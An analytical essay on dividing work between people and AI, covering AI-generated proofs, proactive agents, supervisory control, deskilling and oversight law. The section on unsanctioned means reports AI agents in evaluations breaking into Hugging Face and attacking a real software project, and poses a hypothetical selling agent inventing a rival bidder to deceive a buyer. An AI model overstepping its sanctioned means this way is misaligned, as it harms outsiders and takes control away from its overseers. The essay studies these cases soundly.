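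Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm, which quickly multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are wanted. It starts from a 1982 method and leaves out the steps that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. The model succeeded with an older formula whose gaps happened to fall in the right places. Licklider would not have considered this routine work, since two leading experts had attempted it.

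The authors then simplified and strengthened the algorithm and extended it to further problems. They could extend it because researchers had spent years proving that a fast method for one problem would give fast methods for many others. Most of those proofs had served as evidence that all the problems were hard. Once one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs showed that the others were easier too. People's ideas were therefore essential to the result, though many of them predated the model's involvement.

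In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved a problem about networks that had been open for decades, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point, such as the least cable that will join a group of villages. Their method finds one without making random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

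That is close to the reverse of Licklider's division. In 1957 he logged hours of clerical preparation, after which he saw the answer in seconds. Khanna, Putterman and Song received the answer and did the work that followed. But that work was not clerical, because simplifying a proof takes understanding, and a simpler proof often shows other researchers how to use the idea elsewhere.

Statements like theirs are self-reports, but fairly credible ones, since researchers gain little prestige by crediting a machine with the best part of a paper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship of a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it came about. That seems right, but OpenAI has more to gain from crediting AI, because doing so advertises its technology.

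Other researchers divided the work differently that month, even on closely related problems. The ideas in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) developed "through discussions" with a model, and the authors then verified them. For *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), the authors used two models to check and review the results and to draft the text. Models also helped with some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which comes with files that let a computer verify results step by step. So people don't reliably do the checking either. Claude verified the main results of the 3SUM paper in the same way. Such a check establishes that the proof is valid, but a person relying on it still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem.

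The record is mixed on Licklider's 1960 division of labor, in which people form the hypotheses. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would rule out large quantum speed-ups on most inputs to a certain class of problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that an AI proved it. The case partly fits Licklider's division, since two people supplied the hypothesis that the machine proved.

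People guessed less accurately on a more famous question, how fast the time needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for tables with *n* rows, and over the decades many experts grew very confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 9/4. He had doubted his colleagues' guess, though he admits he had no strong argument. One good guess and one bad one prove little about human intuition, but the bad one shows that a hunch shared by many experts can be wrong for decades and that a machine can now disprove it.

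Mathematics also suits machines because a proof can be checked, which gives a model the clear criterion that Ashby's amplifier needed. Failed attempts mostly go unpublished, so readers cannot tell from these papers how often models produce good ideas. Models may not be as good at producing ideas in history or medicine, where no program can certify the answer.

### Has complementarity moved?

An optimist can accept all this and reply that the partnership continues, only with the work divided differently. When machines took over calculation, people spent more time on ideas. Now that machines produce ideas too, people can choose which questions deserve an answer, connect the results and explain them. Andrew Strominger, one of the four physicists, told the Harvard Gazette that AI would let scientists do more, but that "we have to retool".

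There is evidence that people and machines kept complementary strengths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved on what the model gave them. In experiments, people and machines did better together when creating something than when making decisions. Dividing a task between them in advance may also work better than having both do all of it.

Economics offers a further argument for dividing the work, even if people are better at none of it. Suppose that in a day a model can prove ten small theorems or write two good explanations, while a researcher can prove one theorem or write one explanation. The model is better at both, but in the time it takes to write one explanation it could prove five theorems, while the researcher could prove only one. The two therefore get more done if the researcher explains and the model proves. This holds as long as the model's time is scarce. If running a second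 copy for a day costs less than the researcher's wages, the reason to employ her disappears. And even if she has useful work to do, it doesn't follow that she is in charge.

The optimist's reply is weak because the human share of the work keeps changing so quickly. Aaronson's remark about getting unstuck and the paper by Khanna, Putterman and Song are only 14 months apart, and models already do some of the checking and drafting that was supposed to be left to people. A 2026 list of what remains for people has the same defect as the 1951 list, since it compares people with the machines of its day. None of the theorem papers includes the comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues insisted on. To know whether the authors added more than the model could have, someone would have to give the model another week to simplify and extend its own proof, then compare the result with the authors' version.

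People's ability to judge their own understanding may outlast their other advantages over machines. A researcher who reads a proof is the best judge of whether she has understood it, however capable the model is. A better model could write a better explanation, but she would still have to tell it where she got lost. She would be complementing the machine rather than competing with it, much as Jordan wanted, though her contribution matters only as long as people still care about understanding the answer.

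## When should a machine act without being asked?

In their 1968 paper, Licklider and Taylor described a program that would act for its owner inside a computer network. They named it OLIVER ("on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder") after Oliver Selfridge, who had thought of it. They told readers who thought this sounded like a secretary that secretaries would have OLIVERs too. On command, OLIVER would take notes on what its owner did, read and bought. It would know who his friends were, whose requests mattered most to him and who could see which of his files, and it would learn some of this from experience.

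OLIVER would also handle minor matters and protect its owner from "the demanding world", and it could not do this purely on command. If its owner had to approve every message it held back, he would have to read them all, and the program would save him no time. OLIVER would therefore have to act on its own initiative at times. Its owner might never see the decisions it got wrong, and Licklider and Taylor did not explain how he would find out about them.

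### Shneiderman against Maes

Nearly thirty years later, in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated whether people should want such programs. Shneiderman wanted users to stay in direct control, while Maes wanted software agents that act for them.

Shneiderman argued that people can take responsibility for what a computer does only if they can predict what their own actions will produce. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can easily reverse it. He thought predictability mattered even more in an emergency. Operators in cockpits and reactor control rooms who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped.

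Shneiderman also thought that people who can see all their data notice things nobody planned to look for. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days the authorities took to decide on their treatment. The display showed many more cases over the 25-day limit than officials had expected. It also showed odd lines, which the researchers took for a bug until they clicked on them and found drug arrests that police in one county had made on a single day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. That was a fair point in 1997, but it is weaker now because current models can find patterns without a programmer describing them first. His argument about responsibility does not depend on how capable the machine is.

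Maes began with how computers had changed. Twenty years earlier, a typical computer had one user, and nothing in it changed unless that user changed it. By 1997 the screen was a window onto a network that changed constantly and that nobody had organised, and many users had no training. She thought people with more to keep track of than they could manage had no choice but to delegate. A better interface would not help, she argued, just as she still wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

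The car example supports delegation but not initiative, because a mechanic starts work only when a customer asks. One of Maes's own agents, Kasbah, also waited for instructions. A student could tell it to sell a CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9, and it would haggle with buyers for her. Letizia, another agent from the same laboratory, acted without being asked. It watched what someone read on the web, looked ahead along the links and pointed out pages that might interest them. The best argument for initiative is that people can't ask for things they don't know about. Letizia fits that argument well, but it only made suggestions, which people could easily ignore.

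Maes acknowledged this limit. She chose applications in which mistakes did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. She also pointed out that she and Shneiderman were partly talking about different users, his mostly professionals with well-organised data and hers untrained people on the web.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point," accepting that software could adapt out of sight if users could still predict what it would do, just as a car engine adjusts to the temperature while the driver can still predict what the pedal will do. Neither gave a rule for when an agent should step in.

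### Wait, ask or act?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a rule for when a program should act without being asked. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program may start something. Horvitz tried the idea in a program called LookOut, which read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked her, or drafted the appointment without asking.

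The rule is to act only if the expected utility of acting is higher than that of waiting or asking. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if she didn't. Waiting is worth 1 if she wanted nothing, and 0.4 if she wanted help, since she can still open the calendar herself. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, then:

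- acting is worth 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- waiting is worth 0.4 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

These are equal when *p* = 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625, so above that probability the program should act rather than wait.

Now suppose an unwanted action does some damage and has a utility of −2. Acting is then worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, and the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.83. In general, the threshold is the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from waiting wrongly, so it rises as mistaken actions become more harmful.

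Asking is often a good compromise. A question is less useful than immediate help to a user who wants help, but it is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.7 if she doesn't.

| Probability that she wants help | Wait | Ask | Act | Act, if a mistake has utility −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
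| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, the program should ask when the probability is between about 0.43 and 0.78, and act above that. If a mistake has a utility of −2, it should keep asking up to about 0.93.

Horvitz expected the utilities to change with the situation. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption is more harmful then, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because missing help matters more. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because people wanted time to read it. If it could not work out the date of a meeting, it showed the whole week rather than guess.

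Whoever chooses the utilities controls when the machine acts. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. Most people keep the defaults on most software, so in practice the manufacturer usually decides. A manufacturer that wants customers to notice a new feature has a reason to set the penalty for interrupting them too low.

The calculation also requires a good probability estimate. If a program estimates 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, it acts and gets 0.60 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 0.76. Even so, the approach has lasted. In slides for a course on interaction design, Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems".

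### The paperclip

Microsoft had already given millions of people a program that offered help unasked. Office 97 introduced the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form, a paperclip, became known as Clippy. When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, Clippy displayed a message that they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that the hardest part was deciding when the Assistant should appear, and he regards the letter tip as the decisive mistake.

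*Lumiere Project* explains that the Office 97 Assistant used the probabilistic models from Horvitz's group only when a user asked for help. The Office team added simple rules for offering tips without being asked, and Horvitz's group worried that these would distract people. The group's own prototype estimated whether the user would welcome an interruption at that moment. Each offer came with a "volume control" for setting how readily the program should interrupt.

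The account in Hardcore Software is less favorable to the researchers, describing their approach as inadequate for the time because Office had too many commands and too many possible moments to step in. Both men had reputations to protect. Since Microsoft did not use the group's method to control interruptions in Office 97, we can't tell from Clippy whether it would have worked.

The letter tip does illustrate a mistake that the method is meant to prevent. Someone who types "Dear Anna" is almost certainly writing a letter, but that is little evidence of whether they want help. Suppose only one letter writer in ten does. With the first set of utilities above, interrupting has an expected utility of 0.10, and keeping quiet has one of 0.94.

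The Assistant was on by default, though users could switch it off. Microsoft (2001) turned it off by default in Office XP, saying the software was now so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. That is a flattering explanation for dropping an unpopular feature. The new default left the initiative with users unless they turned the Assistant on.

### High automation and high control

In 1997 Shneiderman favoured automation that kept users in charge, and in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he turned this into a general framework. He argued that designers had wrongly treated human control and automation as opposite ends of one line. He mainly criticised a ten-level scale, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, in which every step up takes some control away from the person. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for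 a veto, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Shneiderman put automation and control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both.

The phone camera is one of Shneiderman's better examples. It sets the exposure, corrects for shaking hands and focuses by itself, but it also previews the picture and lets the user touch whatever she wants in focus. Shneiderman had learned the value of this at the 1997 debate, where someone took photographs with his autofocus camera and nearly all of them were out of focus, because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. The phone automates more than the old camera did and gives the photographer more control, because she can see and correct the mistake before taking the picture.

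Shneiderman did not want high levels of both human control and automation everywhere. An airbag has to act too fast for anyone to approve it, and people who play the piano for pleasure don't want a machine to play for them. He also warned against excessive automation. An automatic system in the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes. Its designers were so sure it could not fail that the manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to override it.

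The camera is enough to show that automation and control can increase together. But in most of Shneiderman's examples, including lifts and dishwashers, a person starts the machine and it works out the details. The person keeps both the initiative and the authority, so we can learn less from these examples about software that starts by itself. It is also unclear how to score control. A lift passenger chooses the floor but not which lift comes, and Shneiderman called for objective measures. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents his framework as a way to reason about both over-automation and over-control.

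Shneiderman has remained skeptical of agents. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he wrote that only people have intentions and that a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He also printed a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shah accepted that AI is a tool but thought the word understated its effects because AI, unlike a hammer, can change what its users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn.

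### Dots and Muse

Bush, Licklider and Engelbart mostly assumed that machines would act only when directed. Companies now advertise machines that act without being asked. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that offers information before the user asks. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying it helps "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". The executive's claim repeats Maes's best argument almost word for word. Axios warned that not everyone would want such a chatbot, and brought up Clippy.

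Agents that go beyond suggestions followed a year later, when OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. These personal assistants are meant to compete with Meta's Muse (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026) and closely resemble the agents Maes described in 1997. Each one is always on and has its own computer in the cloud (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Both companies' agents can get into a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026), and they can complete tasks proactively (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI first offered Dots only on its expensive Pro plan, then added them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

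Spending money is treated differently. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. In Horvitz's terms, the program asks no matter how sure it is that the user wants the purchase. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 agent applied this rule more broadly and asked permission before any action with consequences. The rule makes sense because an unwanted purchase is much worse than an unwanted suggestion. If an unwanted purchase had a utility of −100 on the scale above, the threshold for acting rather than waiting would be 99.4 per cent. But someone still has to decide which actions have consequences. Buying a plane ticket clearly does, but declining a meeting on the user's behalf may look minor to a designer and matter a great deal to the person who called it.

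In a 1995 interview, Maes predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something they didn't want. Rogers spoke to her for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, after such agents had arrived. Maes was still optimistic about personal automation, but her criticisms sounded much like Shneiderman's. She called engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact, and complained that agents were easy to trick and that users trusted them too much.

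### How often people delegate whole tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with the company's Claude models, shows roughly how much people delegate. It classes a conversation as "directive" if the user assigns a task and leaves the model to complete it with little further exchange. In the consumer app, the directive share rose from 27 per cent in late 2024 to 39 per cent in August 2025. A wider category, automation, also includes conversations in which the user mainly passes back error messages or results. That share fell from about 49 per cent in August 2025 to 45 per cent in November, so delegation did not rise steadily. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, the automation share was 77 per cent.

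These figures describe one company's customers and predate Dots. They also measure delegation rather than initiative, since a person who assigns a whole task has still decided to start the work. The important change in who starts work is that a Dot can look through someone's email and find a task on its own.

### A given goal and unsanctioned means

An agent can also take initiative after a person has given it a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. That same month, according to the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests but caused no harm.

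The systems were working on tasks that people had set, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders. They therefore took the initiative in choosing the means, whether or not they had any goal of their own. Samuel, who denied that machines have a will, would probably have said that the attacks came from subsidiary intentions derived from human instructions.

By that standard, every agent that works from a goal rather than step-by-step instructions takes initiative. The important question is whether the person would have allowed the step. Suppose the Kasbah agent keeps its price at $12 until the last day and then drops it to $9. Its owner did not order that move, but she had agreed to moves like it. If the agent instead invents a rival bidder to frighten a buyer into paying $12, it uses a method she never approved, and she has lost control over how it pursues her goal. *Fully Autonomous AI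 Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues on similar grounds against agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, and favors semi-autonomous ones.

The calculation Horvitz described for LookOut would not rule out inventing a bidder. It estimates whether the user has a certain goal, and the owner has already said she wants to sell the CD. It also counts only what each outcome is worth to the user, so it leaves out the deceived buyer, who is in the position Hugging Face was in.

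A designer could add outsiders' losses to the calculation, but the agent would then have to estimate whether each step was acceptable. Even if an unacceptable step had a utility of −100, an agent that was 99.5 per cent sure a step was acceptable would go ahead, and it might be wrong to be so sure. A flat ban on breaking into other people's systems relies less on the agent's estimates. But someone has to think of the ban in advance, which the father in "The Monkey's Paw" failed to do.

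## Can the person in charge still understand and intervene?

Anyone who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps becomes its supervisor. Engineers studied that job in the 1970s, when they wanted machines to work in seas too deep or dangerous for divers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways of dividing such work between an operator and a computer. Under "supervisory control", the machine senses and acts by itself for short periods, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over.

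With SUPERMAN, an experimental system at MIT, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by guiding it to the nut and pressing buttons for each step. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on his control stick, but this required an extra step. The arm had moved since he last held the stick, so their positions had to be matched again before he could carry on.

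### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten-level scale, which Shneiderman later criticised for treating automation and human control as opposites. The table applies four of the levels to an agent that changes software. The wording of the first two follows slides from a workshop (GSAW, 2020).

| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task | A programmer writes the change |
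| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | The agent drafts three changes and recommends the second |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | The agent publishes its change in ten minutes unless someone objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then reports | The agent publishes the change and sends a summary |

The scale ranks designs by how much say the person has, but not by how well the person can use it. If a programmer at level 6 needs half an hour to understand a change and has less time than that to veto it, she has no basis for deciding. She could veto everything she hasn't understood, but then the agent would be of little use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A programmer who moves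 from level 1 to level 6 goes from writing software to judging it within a time limit.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervisors may also be worse at intervening than the operators they replaced. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples mainly from industrial plants, that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave him the tasks they don't know how to automate. Licklider had made a similar complaint about "semi-automatic" systems. Bainbridge added that automation also takes away the practice the operator needs for the remaining tasks.

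One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do this may have lost the skill, and he has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at that point.

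A supervisor also needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor who has to act quickly doesn't have time to do so. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the next generation of supervisors would never have the experience of running a plant by hand, which the first generation was still drawing on.

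The operator's other task is monitoring, but experiments on attention found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if it fails.

Bainbridge thought the deepest problem was that the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, even though it is there because it does the job better than he does. He can't follow its decisions as fast as it makes them, so he can only check whether they look acceptable. If the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, his sense of what looks acceptable isn't a reliable test. She called monitoring the computer "an impossible task". The override calculation for diagnosis leads to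 the same difficulty, because a person has fewer good reasons to overrule a machine as it improves.

People can check whether some automated systems work without understanding how they make decisions, so Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong for those tasks. A person with a thermometer, for example, can tell whether a thermostat works. Bainbridge's argument applies best where the result is as hard to judge as the decision, or arrives too late to help.

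Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Designers could make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise on a real failure, but that spending is hard to justify to a manager who bought the system to save on operators.

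### Enough time to intervene

Bainbridge's points about skill and Wiener's about speed fit into one condition. A person can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Automation can slow a supervisor's response at every stage. He notices problems later because he has stopped watching closely, understands them more slowly because he has become less familiar with the process, and acts clumsily because he is out of practice. A faster machine also leaves him less time to intervene.

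Bainbridge's example of a fast case is a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, in which some failures develop within a few seconds. An operator who needs even one minute to understand what is happening will be far too late, and more training won't make them fast enough. She concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People can still control a reactor like this, but only beforehand, by deciding whether to build it and how its safety system should respond.

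A slow case is a chemical tank that has to stay cool. Its cooling pipes are gradually clogging, and a controller compensates by opening the coolant valve further, say by one percentage point a day. If the valve starts 40 per cent open, the temperature stays steady for 60 days. Then the valve can't open any further, the tank warms up, and the heat speeds up the reaction. Twenty minutes later, nobody can stop the reaction.

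An operator who watches the valve has two months to call a plumber, but if he watches only the temperature he has 20 minutes, which may be less than he needs just to get a feel for the plant. The figures are invented, but Bainbridge described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of hand. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual trends as well as wrong values.

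### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge gave no figures for how quickly people lose skills they no longer use. Much of the recent debate about AI and lost skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but it ranks low on the ten-level scale because the doctor still does the examination and makes every decision.

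*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. The main comparison covered only the 1,443 examinations done without AI, from about three months before the change to three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent after it, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

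This was not a randomised comparison. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Busier doctors or different patients might explain part of the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

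In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent, down from the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had managed before they had any AI. The drop could reflect a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload that lowered detection rates both with and without AI would explain it equally well. The difference could also be due to chance.

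*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

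| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had used it. The result for the less experienced group is less reliable, because three of its seven doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase and all seven had gained practice in the meantime. The result for experienced doctors is firmer and hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one.

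Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies may be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark something may look less carefully on a day without it, then go back to looking carefully once the software is gone for good. On that reading, the Polish doctors were relying too much on the software but had not lost their skill.

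That is reassuring about doctors' careers, but less so about their ability to intervene. When software fails without warning, the doctor who has to notice the failure was relying on the software that same morning. She is in the same position as the Polish doctors, and she does not have months to recover.

Other evidence is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but it evaluated only six doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the field, describes the studies of skill loss as inconsistent. I would treat the Polish result as a plausible warning rather than an established effect.

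In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a loss of practice is necessarily bad. They argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame may give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The loss becomes unsafe, they write, only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without the AI, and having doctors work regularly with it switched off, much as Bainbridge advised 42 years earlier that operators run the plant by hand.

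### Twice the code and no rise in the revert rate

Software gives a supervisor more time than a reactor does, because programmers can often undo a mistake. At many companies, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. If the change causes trouble, someone reverts it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They did so in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

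| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

Reverts per developer increased, but more slowly than changes overall, so the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. If review had simply failed and let more faults through, we would expect that share to rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as people used to, AI may make fewer of the mistakes that force a revert, or human reviewers may never have caught many of those mistakes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

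He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, and that the company may have used AI for its safer changes. I would add that a revert is itself an intervention, which requires someone to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change. If fewer people understand the code, reverts could stay rare while faults accumulate. The study also ended in the month the company reached its target, which left little time for slow problems to appear. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that anyone could still take over the code if the AI tools failed.

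Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that publish AI software and found that people reviewed less of it as signs of AI automation increased. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

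Reviewers also use AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 89 per cent said they checked whether AI comments on changes they reviewed were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. A developer who asks one model to explain code written by another may understand the code well, but like Engelbart's architect, she has to use part of the system to check the rest.

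### Explaining a theorem on video

Mathematicians and computer scientists face a similar problem with proofs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own papers. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

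STOC 2027 requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which a listed author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. No author may submit more than five papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

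At 25 minutes each, the talks make about 690 hours of video. Divided among the committee's 99 members, that is seven hours per person, or 21 if three people watch each talk. That is a lot of viewing, but people could do it.

The rule is unusual because it treats understanding as something a person should demonstrate. It is also easy to get around, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but viewers can't question a recording. A short live conversation would be a better test but far harder to arrange for 1,665 papers. The committee calls its rules experiments, which seems right.

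The video tests whether an author can explain the proof, which is separate from whether the proof is correct. A proof can have a hole in it even if its author explains it fluently, and a computer can verify one that no author could explain. STOC wants authors to understand their proofs mainly so that its talks are worth attending. The stakes are higher for a person supervising a machine, who needs understanding to know when to step in.

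### The right to decide and the ability to decide well

The Polish doctors were free to ignore the software throughout the study, but their ability to decide well may have declined. The programmer with a ten-minute veto is in a similar position. A law can grant someone the right to decide, but deciding well also takes time, information and practice.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to ensure that people can both understand "high-risk" AI systems and intervene in them. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stay aware of the human tendency to trust it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. An inspector can quickly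 confirm that a system has a stop button, but it is much harder to check that a tired employee will notice an abnormality, and the article sets no minimum score for this.

The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products.

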